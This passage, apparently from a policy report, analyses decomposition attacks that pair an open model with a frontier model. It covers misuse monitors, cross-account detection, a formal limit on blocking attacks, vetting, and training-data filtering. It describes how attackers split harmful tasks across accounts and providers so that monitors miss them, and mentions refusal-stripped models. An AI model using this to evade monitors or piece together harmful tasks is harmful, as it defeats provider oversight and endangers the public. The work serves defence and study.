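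They compared 17 monitor setups, including Yueh-Han's prompts, and measured whether and when each one first raised a flag. A flag counted as well timed if it fell in the "harm window", which starts when the agent first commits to a harmful step and ends when it carries out the overall goal. The table shows results for six setups that used Google's Gemma 4 26B as the monitor. The figures are percentages of the harmful conversations, at thresholds that flagged at most 10% of the harmless ones.

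| What the monitor read and judged | Flagged at any point | First flag in the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 78.4 | 33.4 |
| Whole conversation so far, judged for its overall purpose | 95.6 | 16.6 |
| Whole conversation so far, judged for the agent's latest action | 94.3 | 43.3 |
| Passages that a model had first picked out as relevant | 93.2 | 49.5 |
| User requests and tool outputs so far (Yueh-Han's basic prompt) | 94.4 | 13.6 |
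| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 94.9 | 26.1 |

Reading the whole conversation raised detection from 78% to about 95%. But even with the best setup, the first flag fell within the right time window in only half of the harmful conversations, and nearly all the badly timed flags came too early.

An early flag can be justified. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 of them, and in all but one, something harmful had already appeared in the conversation. A provider that mainly wants to stop attacks might also prefer an early flag to a late one. The researchers found stronger evidence of a problem in conversations where the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, even the monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations, although the refusal had already prevented the harm. The monitors were apparently responding to how harmful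 the conversation sounded.

The 10% allowance for false alarms is generous for a service with millions of users. The test also put every part of the attack in one conversation, so the monitor didn't have to identify which requests belonged together. In the two-model attacks described earlier, each part goes to a new conversation.

### Comparing requests across accounts

The per-user monitors work only if one account makes all the requests. If an attacker uses several accounts, the provider has to link them. In a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers divided their work against about thirty targets into tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions, according to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a method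 meant to do this automatically while an attack is still under way.

In the attack built for testing, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b acted as orchestrator and handed narrow pieces of work to agents running GPT-5.2. On a difficult subset of CyBench, gpt-oss-120b solved none of the tasks alone and 36.7% to 40.0% of them with these agents. The software around the model also changed between the two settings, so GPT-5.2 may not account for all of the improvement.

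The monitor gives every request a suspicion score and groups it with earlier requests of similar meaning, whichever account they came from. Most requests need no further checks. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, or a new request is suspicious on its own, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether they form one attack. The added delay is negligible for about 99% of requests.

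The researchers hid the attacks among ordinary coding and web-browsing conversations and compared this monitor with one that judged each conversation alone.

| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught (%) | Benign conversations refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation alone | 75.0 | 2.72 |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1 to 87.2 | 2.35 to 3.09 |
| 100 | Each conversation alone | 55 | 1.47 |
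| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8 | 1.47 |

Comparing accounts helped in both conditions, although both monitors caught fewer attacks when benign traffic was heavier. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, but a single refusal might only delay the attacker. At the lowest false-alarm rate in the table, 1.47%, a service would refuse 14,700 of every million benign conversations. Attacks on a real service are presumably much rarer than one conversation in 100, so nearly all of its refusals would affect honest users.

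Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor with full access to its workings. The researchers used the weaknesses they exposed to improve it. The attacks also showed that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks more often as related attempts built up across sessions, because people developing a jailbreak tend to reuse variants of it. Even so, Brown and colleagues conclude that stateful monitoring "does not solve distributed misuse".

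*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, which does not use account data. Yueh-Han's monitor needs to know which requests come from the same person, and Sun, Li and colleagues assume that a provider may have no reliable way to tell. They trained a small language model to place parts of the same harmful goal close together, even when the parts concern different subjects, so a new request that lands near an earlier one is a warning sign. A second, unaltered model recognises near-copies of requests that the system has already judged and repeats the earlier decision, which reduces false alarms. On data with 8,681 harmful goals and hundreds of thousands of harmless ones, TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of the harmful goals in the test set while blocking under 0.2% of benign requests.

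That false-alarm rate is far lower than in the other studies, but again the benign requests were mostly for different things. Cross-account monitoring also requires a provider to keep and compare the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong.

### When the provider cannot tell who combines the answers

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) examines how well any monitor of this kind could perform at best. In its setting, the provider sees every request in full and knows which accounts appear to belong together, for example from login or payment details. The provider does not know who combines the answers afterwards, because this happens outside the service.

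Suppose three unconnected accounts each ask for one of the three pieces of a harmful task. They may belong to one attacker, or to three strangers who each need one piece for honest work. The provider's records are identical in both cases, so any monitor using those records must treat them the same way. A better classifier would not change this, nor would checking the model's answers, which are also identical.

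Sun and colleagues turn this into a formula for the simplest case, in which the attacker asks for each piece once. Suppose that c honest users ask for a particular piece and the provider cannot tell the attacker's request from theirs. If it blocks the attacker's request with probability r, it also blocks each honest one with probability r, or c × r of them on average. Blocking one necessary piece is enough to stop a task, so the cheapest choice is the piece that the fewest honest users want. Let d be the number of matched benign requests for that piece, and let D be the sum of d over all the harmful tasks. Stopping every task with probability r then costs at least D × r blocked benign requests. If the provider is willing to block B of them on average, r can be at most B/D, and

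lowest attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D).

Here "attack success" is the success rate on whichever task the monitor protects least. A provider can reach this limit by making one random choice for the whole attack. With probability B/D it blocks every request for the cheapest piece of each task, and otherwise it blocks nothing.

The result rests on four main assumptions:

- The attacker settles on all the requests beforehand and tries each piece only once.
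- The listed pieces are the only way to complete each task.
- No request supplies a piece for more than one task.
- Nothing in the provider's records makes the attacker's request more likely than a matched benign one to be the attacker's.

In other respects the formula favors the provider. It assumes that the provider knows exactly which piece each request supplies, knows how popular each piece is relative to the others, and has unlimited computing power. An actual monitor with the same records would do no better than the formula's result under these assumptions.

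### What it costs to stop every attack

To put numbers into the formula, the researchers wrote small programming tasks with a harmful purpose, which two commercial models refused when given the whole task. An open model of 35 billion parameters, modified to remove its refusals, split each task into requests and assembled the answers. Software checks confirmed a working result for 262 of 491 tasks, or 53%. The tasks were designed to be easy to divide, with each requiring two to six separate outputs, so this figure doesn't show how often real attacks can be split. The main analysis used 91 of the tasks, which needed 365 pieces in total.

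If each piece has exactly one matched benign request, then d is 1 for every task and D is 91. To stop every attack, the provider has to block 91 of the 365 benign requests, or 24.9%. This share is about a quarter because the average task has four pieces and the provider has to block one of them. If the provider will block no more than 1% of the matched requests, B is 3.65, and attacks still succeed with probability 1 − 3.65/91, or 96%.

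A larger set contained 11,393 matched benign requests, between 10 and 53 for each piece. Language models wrote almost all the variants, and the researchers kept those whose answers passed the same software checks as the attacker's. D was 1,998, so stopping every attack would block 17.5% of the benign requests. This share is lower than 24.9% because the provider can choose to block the less popular pieces. If the provider blocked at most 1% of benign requests, attacks would still succeed about 94% of the time.

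Neither percentage is an estimate for an actual service, because nobody outside the providers knows how many honest users ask for each piece. Real demand could be far more uneven. If three pieces of a task had 1,000 matched requests each and the fourth had five, blocking the fourth would stop the task and affect only five of 3,005 requests. The formula therefore allows for blocking a task with little effect on honest users when the task depends on something few of them need.

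The 1% cap is also a choice. If matched requests made up 1% of all benign traffic, blocking 17.5% of them would refuse fewer than two in every 1,000 benign requests. By that measure, stopping every attack would seem to burden benign users less than the false alarms in the cross-account study. But the refusals would be concentrated on people who needed one of the blocked pieces. They would be refused every time, and many of them might be working on defences against the same attack. A provider might accept this to stop a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but probably not to stop routine hacking.

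### When honest users are recognisable

The formula gives the worst case for the provider because it assumes that honest users' histories are no more useful than the attacker's. If honest requests for a piece keep coming from the same accounts while the attacker's comes from a new one, the provider can allow the established accounts and block the new one. An honest customer is then wrongly refused once at the start and not again. Sun's team found that in this case the provider could stop every single-attempt attack while blocking about 0.8% of matched benign requests, compared with 17.5% when every honest user also looks new.

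Most services probably fall between these extremes. When the researchers randomly sorted the benign requests into account groups many times, with a 1% cap and a simple rule against newcomers, the median attack success was 80%, and the middle 90% of results ranged from 36% to 91%. The same monitoring rule can therefore be fairly useful or nearly useless, depending on a service's customers.

Repeated attempts from accounts that the provider cannot connect weaken all of these defences, including the rule that favours familiar accounts.

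Glukhov and colleagues left open whether a provider could protect dangerous knowledge with less burden on honest users by considering who is asking. Sun's results suggest that it could, if what it knows about its users distinguishes honest ones from attackers.

### Testing actual monitors against matched requests

Sun's team also tested versions of the earlier monitors on these tasks, allowing each to block at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The version of Yueh-Han's sequential monitor did best among those that stayed within both limits in the main test, but attacks still succeeded against it 97.6% of the time. The versions of the cross-account monitor and TwinGate blocked nothing, because any threshold strict enough to stop attacks exceeded one of the limits.

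This comparison disadvantages the original monitors. The judge was a language model with only 2 billion parameters, and it read at most the first 400 characters of the current request. The typical matched request was over 6,000 characters long and opened with background material, so the judge rarely saw what the user wanted. TwinGate read less than 5% of each typical request. A repaired version that read more still blocked nothing within the limits. The test therefore provides little evidence about how a well-built monitor with a strong judge would perform.

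More convincing evidence comes from a comparison in which the monitors did not have to interpret the text. The researchers gave three monitors exact information about which piece each request supplied and varied only how the monitors grouped the requests. The table shows the results, in per cent, when the attacker tries each piece once and uses a new account for each request.

| How the monitor groups requests | Attack success | Matched benign requests blocked |
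|---|---|---|
| By account group | 100 | 0 |
| All users together | 0 | 22.3 |
| By who actually combines the answers | 0 | 0 |

The first monitor never finds a full set of pieces in one place. The second constantly finds full sets because it combines requests from unrelated users. The third makes no mistakes, but it has information that no provider can get from its request records.

### Why the results differ

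The favourable studies are consistent with Sun's limit because the researchers supplied a link between an attacker's requests that Sun's provider lacks. The per-user monitors had all of an attacker's requests under one account, and the October 2026 benchmark had them in one conversation.

The cross-account monitor and TwinGate had to infer the link between requests from similar meaning or purpose. This can work when few honest users make similar requests, as was probably true of the traffic in those tests. When many honest users want the same pieces, similarity shows what people are asking for but not whether one person will combine the answers. The 65.8% detection rate against heavy benign traffic may therefore be too high for a service with many security researchers as customers, and the 96% attack success rate is too high for one whose customers are mostly long-standing businesses.

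Neither result settles how well stateful monitoring works against the people who misuse models today. Many of the attackers whose logs Cisco Talos recovered made little effort to hide their activity, and Anthropic connected the sessions of the 2025 campaign. Monitoring can catch careless attackers, though it may miss careful ones. It is also likely to improve with better evidence about who is behind an account, which identity checks could supply.

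However, no provider sees the work done by the open model or the requests sent to other companies' models. This makes it hard for a provider even to learn from its decisions. It usually cannot find out whether blocking a request stopped an attack or turned away an honest user, and it may never learn what the answer to an allowed request was used for.

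## Controlling access and changing the open model

A two-model attack needs both models, so weakening either one can stop it. Which one to weaken depends on what limits the pair. In the Microsoft experiments by Russinovich and colleagues, Gemma-4-12B recovered only 2 of 21 CyBench tasks with GPT-5.5's help, while the larger Gemma-4-31B recovered 8 of 14. Tighter safeguards on GPT-5.5 would make little difference to an attacker who had only the smaller Gemma, because the open model was the limiting factor. With Gemma-4-31B, GPT-5.5's answers probably turned some failures into successes, so withholding them would have made a difference.

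A remedy also fails if the attacker can easily replace the weakened model. Only a few companies offer frontier models, and each can change what its model answers at any time. Open models are far more numerous. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025. Measures applied to closed models can therefore affect attacks that are possible now, while measures applied to open models mostly affect attacks that need a better open model than those already published.

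### Vetted access to the strongest models

Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Any customer can use Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards in some areas, is available only to approved customers. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers when it launched in June 2026, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). By November, organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

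OpenAI started a similar scheme for security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they passed identity checks. Verified users can apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer of their requests. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, OpenAI wants to use objective criteria so that legitimate users, large or small, can qualify, but it began with a limited group of vetted companies and researchers.

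Vetting can help where filters cannot, because an honest specialist may need the same answer as an attacker. Suppose 1,000 people ask a question in a restricted field, one of them is an attacker, and 900 of the 999 honest people have passed a check that the attacker would fail. A provider that answers only verified users turns away 99 honest people, whereas refusing everyone would turn away 999. This makes it more practical to withhold a whole field from unverified users, including answers to questions that look harmless. Doing so can stop a decomposition attack if one of the necessary parts falls within that field.

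Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, an attacker without approval can still get help from Anthropic's strongest public model with any programming question that doesn't trigger the safeguards. At the June launch, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that did trigger them. Opus 4.8 was also a consultant in the Microsoft study, where Gemma-4-31B recovered seven of nine CyBench tasks with its help. Falling back on a weaker model therefore protects only against tasks that need the stronger one, unless the weaker model also refuses.

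Safeguards also catch some harmless requests from ordinary users. Anthropic acknowledged this about Fable 5's safeguards, which it expected to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. The change must have helped many biologists, but it also reopened part of the field to people looking for harmless pieces of a harmful task.

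The number of people in a vetting scheme shows how many defenders it serves but doesn't measure how many attackers it stops. The best evidence that strong safeguards deter anyone is Anthropic's report that Zhipu gave up on copying Fable. But Zhipu then turned to other models, so restricting one frontier model may only lead an attacker to use another. Vetting also creates a new risk, because someone who misuses an approved account faces looser safeguards and may not need to split the task. Approved users still need monitoring for this reason.

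Restricting a closed model also works only until open models catch up, because an attacker can then consult a large open model instead. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

### Identity checks, new accounts and privacy

Providers could also check the identity of ordinary customers. An attacker who sends only harmless-looking requests would pass, but the check could show that several accounts belong to one person. The proofs about unconnected accounts show that monitoring needs this link. The check would fail to link the accounts if they belong to several people or if the attacker gets around it. The distillation campaigns used thousands of fraudulent accounts, so a weak check would not stop a well-funded group.

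Another option is to limit how many questions a new account can ask. Suppose a provider allows 50 technical questions a day. Someone who wanted 5,000 answers to train an open model would need 100 days with one account. But Gemma-4-31B solved one of its security tasks after three questions, which is well within that limit. Limits on new accounts would therefore work much better against the collection of training data than against consultation. They would also inconvenience new businesses with a lot of legitimate work.

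Checking everyone's identity has a more serious drawback, which is that it attaches names to questions people may have good reasons to ask privately. A patient may not want to reveal an illness, and a company may not want to reveal unfinished code. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) lists data retention among the subjects of customer feedback that the new version was meant to address. Stateful monitoring depends on records that such customers may want deleted, because a provider cannot compare a new conversation with one it has erased.

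If a provider asked for identification only in restricted fields, most use could stay private, but the provider would have less information for linking accounts. People who need more privacy can run an open model on their own machines, which is one reason to keep good open models available.

### Sharing information between providers

An attacker can also split a task between companies. In the earlier example, the task has four pieces. Of every 1,000 people who ask for the first piece, one is an attacker, and the honest users have a 10% chance of asking for each of the other pieces. If the attacker gets two pieces from one company and two from another, the first company has about 101 customers who asked for both of its pieces, and 100 of them are honest. The companies would have to combine their records to find the roughly two people who asked for all four.

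To do this, the first company would have to give a competitor information about 100 honest customers for each attacker. The companies would also need a reliable way to match customers across their records. Sharing only details of accounts closed for abuse would be much less intrusive, but it would miss attackers whose requests had raised no suspicion at either company.

Companies already share some information by publishing threat reports, which help others recognise known groups and methods. But publication can be slow. Anthropic's September 2026 report described a campaign by Xiaomi that had ended in April. Tse and colleagues recommend shared early warnings and a joint response to incidents. They also suggest that developers of open models could learn from abuse seen on closed models how people are likely to misuse downloaded ones. They accept that much use of open models would remain invisible.

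### Why a release is final

A developer cannot recall weights that people have saved, so it has to make an open model safe before publishing it. A licence doesn't reliably prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues note that people allegedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, although the licence forbade it.

Tse and colleagues suggest that sites that host models take over some of the checks that the developer can no longer make, such as verifying who downloads a model. A site could also remove versions altered for harmful use. Removing them would deter people who rely on finding such a model ready-made, but would not affect those who already have a copy or can make their own.

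Even if every developer published only safe models from now on, attackers would still have today's models. They could pair Gemma-4-31B with each new frontier model that answered its queries. Changing future open models can therefore prevent only the additional harm that a better orchestrator would enable.

### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Leaving harmful material out of training can make an open model less dangerous. In October 2026, Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro and published a comparison with a version trained without the filtering. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. A model solved a task if it ran code of its choice on the target within three attempts (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The table gives Moonshot's results as reported in Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

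| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the filtering | 90.5 |

Without filtering, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one version to the next. Filtering removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth, which doubled the share of tasks that the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. The higher failure rate matters more if an attack requires several successes in a row. If an attacker had to exploit five flaws, each as hard as the average task and with independent chances of success, the probability of exploiting all five would fall from 61% to 35%. If exploiting any one of three such flaws were enough, the probability would fall only from 99.9% to 99.3%.

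Attackers can also switch models. Without Moonshot's filtering, an attacker who wanted the higher-scoring of the two companies' open models would have used K3.1 Pro, at 90.5%. That attacker can now use V4.1-Flash, at 85.7%, so the filtering lowers the score available to them by 4.8 points instead of 9.5.

Filtering had a limited effect partly because Moonshot applied it late. The company's Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training. Moonshot removed security material from this later training, so anything K3 had already learned about hacking could remain. The extra training still raised the score by 47.7 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from general practice in programming and long tasks, which Moonshot kept because customers want those skills.

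An orchestrator needs the same general skills to ask useful questions and use the answers. A filter that removes knowledge about hacking may leave these skills intact, and a frontier model can then supply some of the missing knowledge. If a consultant helped K3.1 Pro solve half of the 19% of tasks it fails alone, the pair would solve 81 + 0.5 × 19 = 90.5% of tasks, the same score as the unfiltered model alone.

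The figure of one half is only an illustration. Filtering might also make a model worse at using help, because a model that knows very little about a field may not know what to ask or may fail to spot a bad answer. Moonshot could test this by running both versions of K3.1 Pro with and without a consultant. If filtering lowered the pair's score as much as it lowered the score of the model alone, the missing knowledge would be hard to replace by asking the consultant.

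Moonshot's K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion parameters, so few attackers could run it on their own hardware. The models of around 30 billion parameters in the Microsoft study are more practical for most people. Evidence from K3.1 Pro may not carry over to these smaller models, because they have less general ability to make up for what a filter removes.

### Filtering earlier, and its cost to defenders

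Filtering dangerous material out of the training data from the start looks more promising. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained this way resisted attempts to restore the harmful ability far better than models altered after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But one of these studies, *Deep Ignorance*, also showed that a filtered model can still use dangerous information given to it while it is working, which is how an open model receives a closed model's answers.

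How well filtering training data works also depends on the subject. Bengio and colleagues concluded in their 2025 update that filtering may work better against complex harmful behaviour, such as help with weapons, than against simple behaviour, such as offensive writing. They also noted that developers cannot be sure of finding every harmful text in such large datasets. Hacking is especially difficult to filter out because much of it is ordinary programming. Knowledge specific to a biological weapon may be easier to separate from the rest of biology, although an attacker can still ask a frontier model about the harmless parts.

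Filtering an open model removes the same knowledge for defenders as for attackers. According to Maier, Moonshot argues that open models help people check old software that rarely gets a security review. This is a good argument for openness, particularly for small organisations that cannot get approval for Mythos or GPT-5.4-Cyber. If closed models are restricted and open models are filtered, these organisations will get less help from both, while a well-funded attacker may still find a way to combine them.

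Moonshot also says that it doesn't want open models to extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That comparison treats the closed models as substitutes, though an attacker whom they refuse can't use their full ability and may get more from a somewhat weaker model that doesn't refuse. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American government agencies compared Kimi K3 with closed models whose outer safeguards they had turned off, which shows which model is more capable but not which is more useful to an attacker.

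### Refusals that survive alteration

A filter is meant to make an open model less able to do harm. Developers can also try to train in refusals that are hard to remove, a property called tamper resistance. This could stop a two-model attack even if the open model kept its planning skills, because it would refuse to orchestrate the attack.

Developers haven't yet found a reliable way to make an open model's safeguards durable. Bengio and colleagues found that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning, and Tse and colleagues cite a study in which ten unrelated examples were enough. Tse and colleagues also warn that common tests can overstate how durable safeguards are. Some researchers are trying to keep dangerous abilities in separate parts of a model that the developer can leave out of the release, but they have demonstrated this only in small models. Others would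 encrypt the weights so that the model runs only with permission, but no one has shown that this works at frontier scale.

Many open models don't consistently refuse harmful requests. In the government test, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attacks on software. Making refusals permanent would achieve little if the model refused too few requests to begin with.

Durable refusals could benefit honest users because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, people who adapt a model for an innocent purpose can accidentally weaken its safeguards. But a model that resists changes to its refusals may also be harder to adapt for legitimate security work or for research on how models fail. Tamper resistance will protect against misuse for a given task only if every open model good enough to direct that task has it, since attackers need only one that doesn't.

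### Testing an open model with frontier models

Before releasing an open model, its developer could test it together with the frontier models that its users will be able to consult, and compare the results with those of the best pair already available. Suppose Qwen3.6-27B had been the best open model when Google was about to release Gemma-4-31B. On the CyBench tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve, Gemma solved 18 alone and Qwen 16, so testing the models alone would have shown an increase of two tasks. With GPT-5.5's help, Gemma solved 26 and Qwen 22, an increase of four. With 32 tasks, either difference could be due to chance, but a larger paired test would measure how much the release adds to a two-model attack.

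A sound test would include extra tries without a consultant, and a run with a second copy of the open model as the consultant. The test would not affect ordinary users unless it delayed or prevented a release. A small developer might struggle with the expense, and would need permission from the providers of the closed models, whose monitoring could otherwise flag the test as an attack.

Tse and colleagues want developers to test a model again after any important change to its training, design, tools or form of release. Their list does not include the release of a new frontier model, which can make an unchanged open model more dangerous. The closed provider is better placed to deal with this because it can test each new frontier model with the best open orchestrators and restrict some answers if the results are bad.

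A developer can also release an open model in stages. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety tests. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Until it publishes the weights, the developer can still change or withdraw the model. Özcan and colleagues propose requiring evidence of safety before each further step. Staged release gives defenders time to repair flaws, but researchers and companies that need the weights have to wait.

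Better frontier models will appear after the weights are public, however long the delay, so the developer has to leave a margin for them. It could estimate the margin by pairing an older open model with several generations of frontier models. Existing evidence suggests that the margin depends on how the attacker uses the frontier model. A stronger frontier model made little difference in the 2024 experiments on flawed code, but it nearly doubled the improvement when Kaunismaa and colleagues used its answers as training data.
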